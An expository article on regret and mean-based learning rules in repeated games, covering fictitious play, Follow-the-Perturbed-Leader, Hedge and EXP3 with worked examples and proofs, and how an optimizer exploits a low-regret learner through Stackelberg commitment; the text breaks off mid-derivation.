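# Mean-based learning rules and what their regret guarantees do and do not provide against an opponent who anticipates them

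## Repeated games, regret and mean-based rules: the basic terms

In repeated games, a learning rule is a procedure for choosing the next action based on the payoffs of earlier rounds. The best-known rules guarantee low regret, which means that over a long game they earn almost as much as the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Even when a rule meets this guarantee, an opponent who anticipates it can sometimes win more than they could with any fixed strategy.

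Learning rules matter in practice because firms now leave many repeated decisions to software. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, mentions sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) also started from advertising auctions in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, where they studied how a seller should behave if the buyer bids by a learning rule. They had some reason to study this, because earlier empirical work had found that most bidders on the search engine Bing behaved consistently with low regret.

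### The game and its two players

Two players play the same finite game for T rounds. In each round they choose actions simultaneously, and a table gives both players' payoffs for every pair of actions. Each player's total is the undiscounted sum of its payoffs over all rounds. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) named the players the *learner* and the *optimizer*, and later papers have kept these names. The learner chooses its actions by applying a learning rule to past payoffs. The optimizer knows that rule and both players' payoffs, and plans its play over all T rounds.

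A pure strategy plays a single action with certainty. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and its payoff is the average of the actions' payoffs weighted by those probabilities. In the game below, the optimizer picks the row and the learner picks the column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

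A *best response* is an action that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. The learner's best response to Up is Left, and to Down it is Right. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The optimizer gets one point more from Up than from Down whatever the learner does, so the only equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the optimizer 2 and the learner 1.

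If the optimizer announces a mixed strategy first and sticks to it, playing Up with probability p, the learner expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right. Right is therefore a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. Against Right, the optimizer earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it does best by choosing p = 1/2, the highest value at which Right is still a best response. It then earns 3.5 per round, compared with 2 in the Nash equilibrium.

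This 3.5 is the game's *Stackelberg value*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg: the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the learner best responds. In symbols,

$$V = \max_{\alpha}\ \max_{b \in \mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b),$$

where α runs over the optimizer's mixed strategies, BR(α) is the set of the learner's best responses to α, and $u_O$ is the optimizer's expected payoff. The second maximum settles ties in the optimizer's favour. At p = 1/2 the learner is in fact indifferent between Left and Right, and the formula simply assumes Right. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, point out that this is a convention of the benchmark and no prediction of what a learning rule will do at a tie. In the example the convention matters little, since p = 0.49 makes Right strictly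 better for the learner and still earns the optimizer 3.49.

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is never lower than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher. In a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the two are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so the optimizer gains nothing by committing first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both are zero.

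The Stackelberg value is the natural benchmark because it separates what the optimizer can earn with a fixed strategy from what requires a time-varying one. A *fixed mixed strategy* uses the same probabilities in every round, whatever the learner does. Under a mild condition on the game, such a strategy can earn the optimizer the Stackelberg value per round, or as close to it as it likes, against any low-regret learner. To exceed that by a total amount proportional to T, the optimizer needs a *time-varying strategy*, a planned sequence of actions or mixtures that changes during the game. It also needs a learner that can be exploited this way, which some low-regret learners cannot.

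### Regret and swap regret

Once the optimizer has moved in round t, each learner action j has a payoff $r_{j,t}$, including the actions the learner did not play. The *score* of an action is the total payoff it would have earned had the learner played it in every round so far.

What the learner gets to see of these lists varies. With *full feedback* it sees after each round what every action would have earned, as an investor can look up the price of every share and not only of those in the portfolio. With *bandit feedback* it sees only the payoff of the action it chose. An advertiser who enters one bid and learns only how that bid fared is in this position. (The name comes from the slot machine, the one-armed bandit, which shows a gambler nothing about the machines left unplayed.)

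Take a learner with three actions, A, B and C, in a game of six rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Payoff of B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff of C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Learner plays | A | A | B | B | A | B | |
| Learner earns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

*Regret*, which some authors call external regret or best-in-hindsight regret, is the final score of the best single action minus what the learner earned:

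$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{j,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i_t,t},$$

with $i_t$ for the action the learner played in round t. The best single action is A, with 4 points. The learner also earned 4, so its regret is zero. Regret can even be negative: had the learner played C in round 4, it would have earned 5, one point more than any single action.

And yet the learner has something to reproach itself with. It played B in rounds 3, 4 and 6 and earned one point from them, while C would have earned three. *Swap regret* measures this kind of mistake. It is what the learner could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with another action chosen for it in hindsight:

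$$\mathrm{SwapReg} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\pi(i_t),t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i_t,t},$$

where π runs over all ways of assigning a replacement to each action, including the action itself. The best assignment here keeps A as it is and puts C in place of B. That would have brought in 6 points, so the swap regret is 2. In a textbook chapter, the computer scientists Blum and Mansour give the everyday version: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead".

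Swap regret is at least as large as regret, because the permitted assignments include replacing every action with the same one. A learner with low swap regret therefore also has low regret, but the six rounds show that low regret does not guarantee low swap regret. The learner played A in some rounds and B in the others, and it did badly in one of these two sets. Regret does not reflect this because it compares the learner's play with a single action over the whole game.

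Six rounds are too few to judge a rule, because the guarantee concerns how regret grows over long games. A rule is *no-regret*, or low-regret, if its expected regret is *sublinear in T*, written o(T), on every sequence of payoffs. This means that regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. Despite the name, a no-regret rule usually does have regret, and the regret is usually larger in longer games. If it grows like the square root of T, as it does up to a constant for the standard rules, it is about 100 points after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points after a million, so regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A rule that keeps losing 0.01 points per round relative to the best action also has a regret of 100 points after 10,000 rounds, but its regret is linear and reaches 10,000 points after a million.

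### What the comparison holds fixed

This guarantee is strong because it holds on every sequence of payoffs, including *adversarial* sequences chosen to make the rule do as badly as possible. The payoffs need not come from a stable distribution that the learner could gradually estimate. But the comparison always uses the same sequence of payoffs. In the table above, we calculated that A would have earned 4 by keeping the opponent's six moves the same.

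A learner can have zero regret and still suffer a large, avoidable loss if the opponent reacts during play. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an opponent who looks only at the learner's first action. If that action is a particular one, y, the learner loses one point in every later round, whatever it plays. Otherwise, it never loses anything. Over T rounds, a learner who opens with y loses T − 1 points but has zero regret, because all its actions did equally badly in each round. Any other first action would have avoided the entire loss.

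Arora and colleagues proposed a different measure, *policy regret*, which compares the learner's performance with how a single action would have done if played from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted to it. They proved that no rule under bandit feedback can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent with unlimited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural benchmark against strategic opponents who adapt.

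The optimizer can profit without reacting to the learner, so the profit need not come from the learner's guarantee ignoring such reactions. The strategies that Deng and colleagues use against learners are lists of T mixed strategies that the optimizer can write down before the first round. If the learner had played A throughout, it would have met the same moves. The comparison in ordinary regret is therefore fair, and ordinary regret equals policy regret.

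The comparison does not account for how the optimizer chose the list. It did so with the learner's rule in mind, and might have chosen a different list for a different rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis observe that a regret guarantee provides little information about that choice, so the harm to the learner need not show up as regret. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) analyzes the best-known example of a learner exploited in this way, a three-action game from 2019, and finds that the learner's regret is still sublinear.

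### Mean-based rules

To write a good list, the optimizer has to know what the learner will do at each point of the game. Knowing that the learner has low regret is not enough to predict this. However, many low-regret rules, including Hedge, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and versions of EXP3, are also *mean-based*, which makes them predictable. Braverman and colleagues introduced the term in 2017. Roughly, a mean-based rule seldom plays an action whose average payoff so far is well below the best.

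For the exact definition, let $S_t(i)$ be the score of action i before round t. A rule is *gamma-mean-based* if, in every round, after every history and for every pair of actions i and j,

$$S_t(j) > S_t(i) + \gamma T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the learner plays } i \text{ in round } t] \le \gamma.$$

Let T be 10,000 and gamma 0.02, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Then gamma times T is 200, so under the definition an action more than 200 points behind another has a probability of at most 2%. Suppose the learner has three actions with scores of 3,000, 2,750 and 2,700. The second and third are 250 and 300 points behind the first, so the learner plays each of them with a probability of at most 2%, and the first with a probability of at least 96%.

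If the second action's score is 2,850 instead, it is only 150 points behind, and the definition puts no limit on how likely the learner is to play it. The learner may split its probability between the first two actions in any way, or put all of it on the second. The definition also allows any behaviour in the first 200 rounds, because no action can be more than 200 points behind yet.

As Durmann and Kleber note, gamma sets both how far behind an action must be before the limit applies and the limit itself. A rule is called simply *mean-based* if it is gamma-mean-based for some gamma that goes to zero as T grows. If gamma is 2 divided by the square root of T, for instance, it equals 0.02 in the example above. For a million rounds it equals 0.002, so the permitted gap is 2,000 points. This gap is ten times larger in points, but it falls from 2% to 0.2% as a share of the game. An optimizer planning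 a long game can therefore treat the learner as nearly always playing the action with the highest score, except while the top two scores are close.

The original definition includes the payoffs of round t in the score, while Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, like the formula above, count only earlier rounds. One round can change the gap between two actions' scores by at most 1, and Durmann and Kleber show that any rule satisfying either version also satisfies the other with a slightly larger gamma.

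The kind of feedback matters more, because the scores in the definition are the true ones, including payoffs that a learner with bandit feedback never saw. A learner with full feedback can see which actions are far behind and avoid them, but one with bandit feedback has to estimate the scores, so it must keep trying actions that look poor, which a mean-based learner may do only rarely.

The no-regret property bounds how far the learner's earnings can fall short by the end of the game, while the mean-based property limits what the learner will do in the next round, given the scores. According to Durmann and Kleber, a learning rule can have both properties or either one alone.

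The mean-based property is the useful one for the optimizer. The optimizer knows its own moves and the learner's payoff table, so it can track the learner's scores. Deng and colleagues point out that these scores are essentially all it needs to predict a mean-based learner's next action. It does not have to know which rule the learner uses. In their example game, the same sequence of moves works against every mean-based rule.

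## 1951 to 2002: rules that keep regret low against any sequence of payoffs

In 1951 George W. Brown proposed *fictitious play*, a procedure for solving a game by simulating it. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action so far, treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to them. Brown conjectured that this leads two players to optimal strategies in a zero-sum game, and Julia Robinson soon proved it, according to the lecture notes *Fictitious Play*. (Modern textbooks describe a slightly different procedure. As Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Brown's players update their beliefs in a different order.)

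The best response to the opponent's past frequencies is the action with the highest score, because an action's average payoff against those frequencies is its score divided by the number of rounds. Computer scientists call the rule of always playing this action *Follow-the-Leader*. Hartline notes that it is optimal when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution. But Robinson's theorem applies only when both players follow the procedure, and Follow-the-Leader can fail completely against an opponent who does something else.

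### Why a low-regret rule has to randomize

Take two actions, A and B, whose payoffs alternate after a small head start for B.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff of B | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of A before the round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of B before the round | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1½ | 1½ | 2½ |
| Follow-the-Leader plays | A | B | A | B | A | B |
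| Follow-the-Leader earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lead changes in every round, and the leading action always has a payoff of 0 in the next one. If the pattern continues for 10,000 rounds, A scores 5,000 and B scores 4,999.5, while Follow-the-Leader scores 0 (assuming it breaks the tie in round 1 in favour of A). Its regret is therefore T/2. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), who use nearly the same sequence in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, add that the regret of Follow-the-Leader is never larger than the number of times the lead changes. The rule therefore has low regret when one action pulls ahead and stays there.

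Every *deterministic* rule, meaning one whose next action is fully determined by the past payoffs, has linear regret on some sequence. An opponent who knows the rule can work out its next action, assign that action a payoff of 0 and give every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing in the entire game. With N actions, the opponent hands out (N − 1)T points in total, so at least one action has a score of (N − 1)T/N or more. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2 whenever there are two or more actions.

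The opponent can do this without watching the learner, because it can simulate a deterministic rule and write down the whole sequence of payoffs before the game begins.

Tossing a fair coin in every round, on the other hand, earns 4,999.75 points on average on the alternating sequence, almost as much as A. The opponent may know that the coin is fair, but it has to set the round's payoffs before the coin lands. In general, an opponent that knows all the learner's probabilities can make the likely actions pay badly, but it cannot single out the action the learner is about to draw. However, a fair coin ignores the scores, so if A paid 1 in every round and B paid 0, it would earn only half as much as A on average. A low-regret rule therefore has to favor actions with higher scores without letting small differences in score determine its choice.

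### Hannan's perturbed leader

In 1957 James Hannan published a rule that keeps regret low against any sequence of payoffs. It plays a best response to a smoothed version of the opponent's past play, whereas fictitious play responds to the raw frequencies. Few people noticed the paper, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, who interviewed Hannan for *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010), suspect that its cryptic style and notation were the reason. In the 1990s computer scientists and economists arrived at similar strategies without knowing of Hannan's. Game theorists now call a rule *Hannan consistent* if its regret per round falls to zero or below with probability 1, whatever the opponent does.

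The learner can smooth its choices with random noise by adding a random bonus to each action's score and playing the action with the highest total. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala later gave a much simpler analysis of this rule, called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, and Hartline presents it with a convenient kind of noise that is drawn once, before the game. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the learner flips a coin for each action until it first lands heads, which happens with a small probability ε on each flip, and the number of tails is that action's bonus. With ε = 0.0145, a good value for three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bonuses average about 68 points.

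The proof starts with a hypothetical player who sees the payoffs of round $t$ before choosing and picks the action that will have the highest score once they are counted. This strategy is called *be the leader*. Let $M_t$ be the highest score of any action after $t$ rounds. The action picked in round $t$ has score $M_t$ after the round and had at most $M_{t-1}$ before it, so its payoff in that round is at least $M_t - M_{t-1}$. Over the whole game these differences add up to $M_T$, the score of the best fixed action, so being the leader does at least as well as playing that action throughout. On the alternating sequence it does almost twice as well, because it gets a full point in every round but the first.

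If this player also gets the bonuses, as payoffs from an extra round 0, then by the same argument the largest bonus plus the player's earnings in the real rounds is at least the highest final total of score and bonus. That total is at least $M_T$, since no bonus is negative. So the player earns at least $M_T$ minus the largest bonus in the real rounds. The largest bonus is at most (1 + ln N)/ε on average. Roughly, this is because if the coins for all N actions are flipped at the same time, each flip eliminates a share ε of the coins still in play. After about (ln N)/ε flips only one coin is left, which lasts another 1/ε flips on average.

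The real learner has the same bonuses as this player but cannot see round t in advance. To compare their choices, we start from the scores after round t and assign the bonuses one coin flip at a time, always flipping for the remaining action with the lowest total so far. Tails adds a point to that action's total, while heads ends its bonus and removes the action from the procedure. When only one action remains, its total is at least as high as all the others, so the player with foresight picks it whatever its further flips bring. With probability 1 − ε its next flip is tails, which puts it at least one point ahead. One round can change the gap between two totals by at most one point, so this action also had the highest total before round t, and the learner picks it too (if both break ties in the same way).

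In any round the two thus make the same choice with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever action the player with foresight has picked. Putting the pieces together,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{learner's payoff}] \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\left(M_T - \frac{1+\ln N}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

and since $M_T$ is at most T, the expected regret is at most

$$\varepsilon T + \frac{1+\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

A smaller ε means larger bonuses. These make the learner's choice more stable, but the scores take longer to overcome them. The two terms are equal at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(1+\ln N)/T}$, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T(1+\ln N)}$. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 290 points.

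On the alternating sequence, the gap between the two scores never exceeds half a point. Any difference in the bonuses therefore decides which option leads for the entire game, and the learner earns about 5,000. It fails as before only if the bonuses are equal, which happens in fewer than 1% of games with values of ε like the one above.

The distribution of the noise matters when there are many actions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also analyze noise that is uniform between 0 and $\sqrt{TN}$, and get a regret bound of $2\sqrt{TN}$. With three actions this is 346 points, not much worse than 290. With 1,000 actions it is 6,325 out of a possible 10,000, while the coin-flip bonuses guarantee a regret of at most 562.

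### Hedge

Hedge sets the learner's probabilities directly instead of producing them indirectly by adding noise to the scores. It is based on the multiplicative weight update, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 for prediction problems. Freund and Schapire (1996) adapted the update in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* to the general task of dividing resources among options whose results may follow any pattern.

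Each action starts with a weight of 1. After each round the learner multiplies the weight of action i by $e^{\eta r_{i,t}}$, where η (eta) is a small positive *learning rate*, and it plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. Since the multiplications accumulate, the weight depends only on the score:

$$p_{i,t} = \frac{e^{\eta S_t(i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\eta S_t(j)}}.$$

With η = 0.03, an action that is 10 points ahead of another is 1.35 times as likely to be chosen, an action 100 points ahead is 20 times as likely, and an action 250 points ahead is about 1,800 times as likely. Hedge will count as mean-based because it rarely chooses an action that is far behind. On the alternating sequence, where the gap is half a point, the probabilities stay very close to one half. If the learner tunes η for two actions and 10,000 rounds, it earns about 4,970 points, 30 fewer than A.

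Hartline finds that the usual algebra behind Hedge's guarantee offers little intuition, and for this reason prefers to teach the perturbed leader. But the proof in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi is short, and one can follow what it does. It tracks the sum of all weights,

$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\eta S_t(i)},$$

which starts at $W_1 = N$ because all scores are zero before round 1. The idea is to estimate how much this sum has grown by the end of the game in two ways, once from the best action's score and once from the learner's earnings.

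Write G* for the final score of the best single action. The sum of the weights is at least as large as that action's weight alone, so $W_{T+1} \ge e^{\eta G^*}$ and

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \;\ge\; \eta G^* - \ln N.$$

A good action therefore forces the sum to grow. But the sum can only grow quickly in rounds in which the learner also earns well. In round t it grows by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,t}\, e^{\eta r_{i,t}},$$

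which is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the learner's own probabilities. If payoffs were all alike, this would be e raised to η times the learner's payoff. They differ, and the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. An inequality by Wassily Hoeffding limits the difference. For any random quantity X between 0 and 1,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta X}\right] \le \eta\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

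(The 8 comes from the fact that the variance of such a quantity is at most 1/4, and the variance enters with a factor of η²/2.) Let $g_t$ be the learner's expected payoff in round t and G the sum of these over the game. The logarithm of the growth factor is then at most $\eta g_t + \eta^2/8$, and adding up all T rounds gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \;\le\; \eta G + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

The lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one, so $\eta G^* - \ln N \le \eta G + \eta^2 T/8$. Dividing by η and rearranging yields

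$$G^* - G \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term (ln N)/η covers the cost of learning slowly. It matters most when one action is best throughout and the learner takes its time to concentrate on it. The term ηT/8 covers the cost of reacting too strongly, as Follow-the-Leader does on the alternating sequence. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, η = 0.001 gives a bound of 1,100 points, nearly all of it from slowness, and η = 0.1 gives 136, nearly all from overreaction. The bound is smallest when both terms are equal, at

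$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}, \qquad\text{where it becomes}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

In the example, η is then 0.0296 and each term contributes 37 points, so the expected regret is at most 74 points, or 0.0074 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, reaching 186 points for 1,000 actions.

The 74-point bound applies to the learner's regret averaged over its own random draws, so bad luck can push regret higher in a particular game. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual regret exceeds the bound by no more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$. For δ = 5%, this margin is 122 points, which is larger than the bound itself but also grows only as the square root of T.

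The best η depends on the length of the game, T, which the learner may not know in advance. The learner can then use $\eta_t = \sqrt{8(\ln N)/t}$, which decreases over time and about doubles the bound, to 149 points. A learner who knows that some action will do very well can guarantee much less regret. If the best action falls only 100 points short of the maximum of 10,000, a suitable η lowers the bound to 16.

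Without such knowledge, no rule can do substantially better than Hedge. Suppose each payoff is 0 or 1, decided by its own fair coin toss. Every rule then earns T/2 on average, but the luckiest of N actions earns more, by close to $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ when N and T are large. So for any rule, randomized or not, some sequence of payoffs causes regret of about this size. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that in many zero-sum games, an opponent who knows the rule can force regret of the order of the standard bound.

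Their result covers all of Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL), the family to which Hedge belongs. An FTRL learner chooses the probabilities y that maximize

$$\eta \sum_{i} y_i S_t(i) - h(y),$$

where h is a penalty that is low when play is evenly mixed and high when it concentrates on one action. The penalty $\sum_i y_i \ln y_i$ gives Hedge. Half the sum of the squared probabilities gives another member, which can drop a poor action entirely, whereas Hedge always leaves it some tiny probability. The be-the-leader argument works for this family too. *Adaptive Bound Optimization for Online Convex Optimization* (2010) follows the same three steps, with the penalty in place of the random bonuses. Hedge even belongs to both families, because Hartline notes that a certain distribution of noise (the Gumbel distribution) makes a perturbed leader play exactly Hedge's probabilities.

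### EXP3 and bandit feedback

Both rules need the scores of all actions, including those the learner has not played, which bandit feedback does not reveal. Earlier work on the bandit problem had almost always assumed that each action's payoffs follow a fixed statistical law. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) dropped this assumption in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, allowing an adversary to control the payoffs. The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), is now the standard reference for their rule EXP3, which stands for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation".

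EXP3 runs Hedge on estimated payoffs. If the learner plays action i in round t, it divides the payoff it sees by the probability with which it played i. It enters 0 for all other actions:

$$\hat r_{i,t} = \begin{cases} r_{i,t}/p_{i,t} & \text{if the learner played } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the learner plays an action with a probability of 10% and that action would pay 0.6, the estimate of its payoff is 6 (0.6 divided by 10%) when the learner plays it and 0 otherwise, which averages to exactly 0.6. The same holds for any payoff and any positive probability. The learner never sees what the actions it didn't play would have paid, but over many rounds the errors in its estimates tend to cancel out.

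This *importance weighting* works poorly for actions that the learner rarely plays. When an action has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a single payoff of 1 becomes an estimate of 1,000, and Hedge's guarantee gets worse as the range of its inputs grows. If the probability is 0, the learner gets no information about the action. Suppose A always yields 0.5, while B yields 0 for the first 1,000 rounds and 1 for the remaining 9,000. A learner that permanently stops playing B during the first 1,000 rounds will never find out that B has become the better choice, and its regret will be around 4,000 points.

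The simplest remedy is to explore deliberately. In Hartline's version, the learner follows Hedge with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action completely at random, so that

$$p_{i,t} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde p_{i,t} + \frac{\varepsilon}{N},$$

where $\tilde p_{i,t}$ is Hedge's probability. No action's probability is then below ε/N and no estimate is above N/ε. If one simply inserts this range into the guarantee for Hedge, the regret comes out at no more than $3\,T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$. For three actions and 10,000 rounds that is about 2,070 points, with 7% of the rounds spent on exploration.

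This calculation is too pessimistic, since it treats every estimate as if it could be huge all the time. An estimate of 1/p only occurs with probability p. The expected square of the estimate for action i is therefore $r_{i,t}^2/p_{i,t}$, and averaging it over the learner's probabilities gives

$$\sum_{i} p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{r_{i,t}^2}{p_{i,t}} = \sum_i r_{i,t}^2 \le N.$$

The small probabilities cancel, so the regret from overreaction grows with ηTN, compared with ηT for Hedge with full feedback. Balancing it against (ln N)/η gives regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. Auer and colleagues obtained this rate with a constant of 2.63, or 477 points in the example. That is over six times Hedge's 74, but regret per round still goes to zero as T grows.

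EXP3's regret rate has an additional factor of $\sqrt{N}$ compared with Hedge's, which seems reasonable given that the learner sees one payoff per round instead of N. Hartline observes that even if the true payoffs come from a stable distribution, EXP3's estimates of them do not, because the distribution of the estimates shifts with the learner's own probabilities. A guarantee for stable distributions would therefore not apply to the estimates, so even without an adversary, EXP3 needs a rule like Hedge, whose guarantee covers any sequence.

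### Where the proofs hold the sequence fixed

The proof for Hedge allows the payoffs of round t to be any numbers between 0 and 1, because Hoeffding's inequality applies however they were chosen. The opponent may know η and every probability, and may have chosen the entire sequence to suit itself. It may even react to the learner's earlier draws, because Hedge's probabilities depend on past payoffs and not on which actions the learner drew. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that every rule with this property that has low regret against sequences written in advance also has low regret against opponents who react.

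If the perturbed leader draws its bonuses only once, an opponent who watches it play can gradually infer them and then faces a deterministic rule. Hartline solves this by drawing new bonuses in every round.

The sequence becomes fixed when G* enters the proof. To get $W_{T+1} \ge e^{\eta G^*}$, one adds up what the best action would have earned in each of the T rounds, using the payoffs that actually occurred. The same thing happens in the be-the-leader argument, where the differences add up to $M_T$, the highest score on those very payoffs. In the proof for EXP3, one picks the best action on the true payoffs and then averages over the learner's draws, with that action and those payoffs held constant. (If the opponent reacts to the draws, the best action depends on them as well, and this step needs more care.)

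Regret can therefore miss a large loss when the opponent reacts, as in Arora and colleagues' example of the damaging first action. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a more familiar case, a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Converted from losses into payoffs, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent plays *tit for tat*, which copies the learner's previous move. Defecting earns 1/3 more than cooperating against either move, so a low-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round. The opponent does the same, and the learner earns about 3,300 points in 10,000 rounds, compared with about 6,700 if it had cooperated throughout. Its regret is still close to zero, because cooperating would have earned almost nothing against the moves the opponent actually made.

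An action played from the start is not always the right comparison for the learner. The same paper describes an opponent who gives both of the learner's actions a payoff of 0 in the first half of the game. In the second half, the action that the learner played less often in the first half has a payoff of 1, and the other still has 0. A learner who sticks to either action earns nothing in the entire game, while a low-regret rule soon finds the action with payoff 1 and collects about T/2.

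Neither complication arises with a list of moves written in advance, but the bound does not determine how large G* is. Suppose an optimizer can choose between two lists of moves, and over 10,000 rounds the learner's best action scores 9,000 on the first list and 2,000 on the second. With three actions, Hedge's expected regret is at most 74 points on either list, so its expected payoff is at least 8,926 on the first and at least 1,926 on the second. The optimizer chooses between the lists based on what it earns from each.

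## 2003 to 2019: a fixed mixed strategy played against a low-regret learner

The simplest plan an optimizer can fix in advance is to play the same mixed strategy in every round. In the game below, this is enough to reduce a low-regret learner's payoff to little more than half of what it would earn in equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

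*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses this game to show the advantage of committing first. It is the earlier Up and Down game with each of the optimizer's payoffs lowered by one point. Up still gives the optimizer one point more than Down in either column, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, where each player gets 1. The Stackelberg value is 2.5.

Suppose the optimizer plays Up with probability 45% in every round, whatever the learner does. Left then gives the learner 0.45 on average, and Right gives 0.55. A low-regret learner therefore settles on Right and earns about 0.55 per round, while the optimizer earns 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.45.

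If the learner uses Hedge, with the best learning rate for two actions and 10,000 rounds, it plays Left in about 320 rounds on average, most of them among the first thousand. It gives up 0.1 points in each of these rounds, so its regret is about 32 points, well below the guaranteed maximum of 59. Its regret per round is 0.003 in this game and 0.0003 in a game of a million rounds. Despite this low regret, the learner earns about 5,470 points in the shorter game, compared with 10,000 in the equilibrium.

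In every round, exactly one of the two columns pays the learner 1, so the better column scores at least 5,000 on any sequence of moves, and Hedge guarantees the learner at least 4,941. The optimizer has no interest in harming the learner, but it still drives the learner's payoff close to this minimum.

The optimizer also gives up some payoff. Once the learner has settled on Right, the optimizer would get 3 from playing Up. But each round of Up adds a point to Left's score, and if the optimizer played only Up, the learner would switch to Left and the optimizer would get only 1. The optimizer therefore plays Down in 55% of the rounds to keep the learner on Right.

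In the usual account of commitment, the leader cannot back out and the follower sees the leader's strategy before moving. Conitzer notes that a promise to play Down would achieve nothing in this game, because the leader would be tempted to play Up and the follower would expect that. Against a learning rule, the optimizer doesn't have to announce anything or convince anyone, because the learner reacts to its scores, which depend only on what the optimizer has played.

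### The theorem for all low-regret rules

Deng and colleagues proved in 2019 that an optimizer can do the same in almost any game. Let V be the Stackelberg value, and suppose that the learner follows a no-regret rule and has no weakly dominated action (a condition explained below). Then for every ε > 0, some fixed mixed strategy earns the optimizer at least

$$(V-\varepsilon)\,T - o(T).$$

The learner's rule need not be mean-based, and the optimizer does not have to know which rule the learner uses. The theorem extends a result by Braverman and colleagues, who showed that a seller facing a no-regret buyer can always earn at least the best revenue from a single auction.

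The small loss ε is there because of ties. If the optimizer plays Up exactly half the time, both columns give the learner an average payoff of 0.5. Hedge then plays each column half the time on average, and the optimizer earns 1.5 per round instead of 2.5. A different low-regret rule might favour Left whenever the scores are close, which would leave the optimizer with about 0.5. The regret guarantee does not rule this out, because a learner loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good actions.

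Ties of this kind are normal when the optimizer gains from mixing. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that for generic payoffs, meaning all but a negligible set of games, the best commitment is either a stable pure strategy or an unstable mixed one. An optimizer that gains from mixing must therefore deviate slightly from the theoretical optimum.

Let α be the Stackelberg strategy and b the response that the optimizer wants. To break the tie, the optimizer needs another strategy α′ against which b is better for the learner than every other action, by a margin of at least κ > 0. In the example, α′ is simply Down, against which Right pays 1 and Left pays 0, so κ = 1. The optimizer then mixes a little of α′ into its strategy:

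$$\alpha^* = (1-\delta)\,\alpha + \delta\,\alpha'.$$

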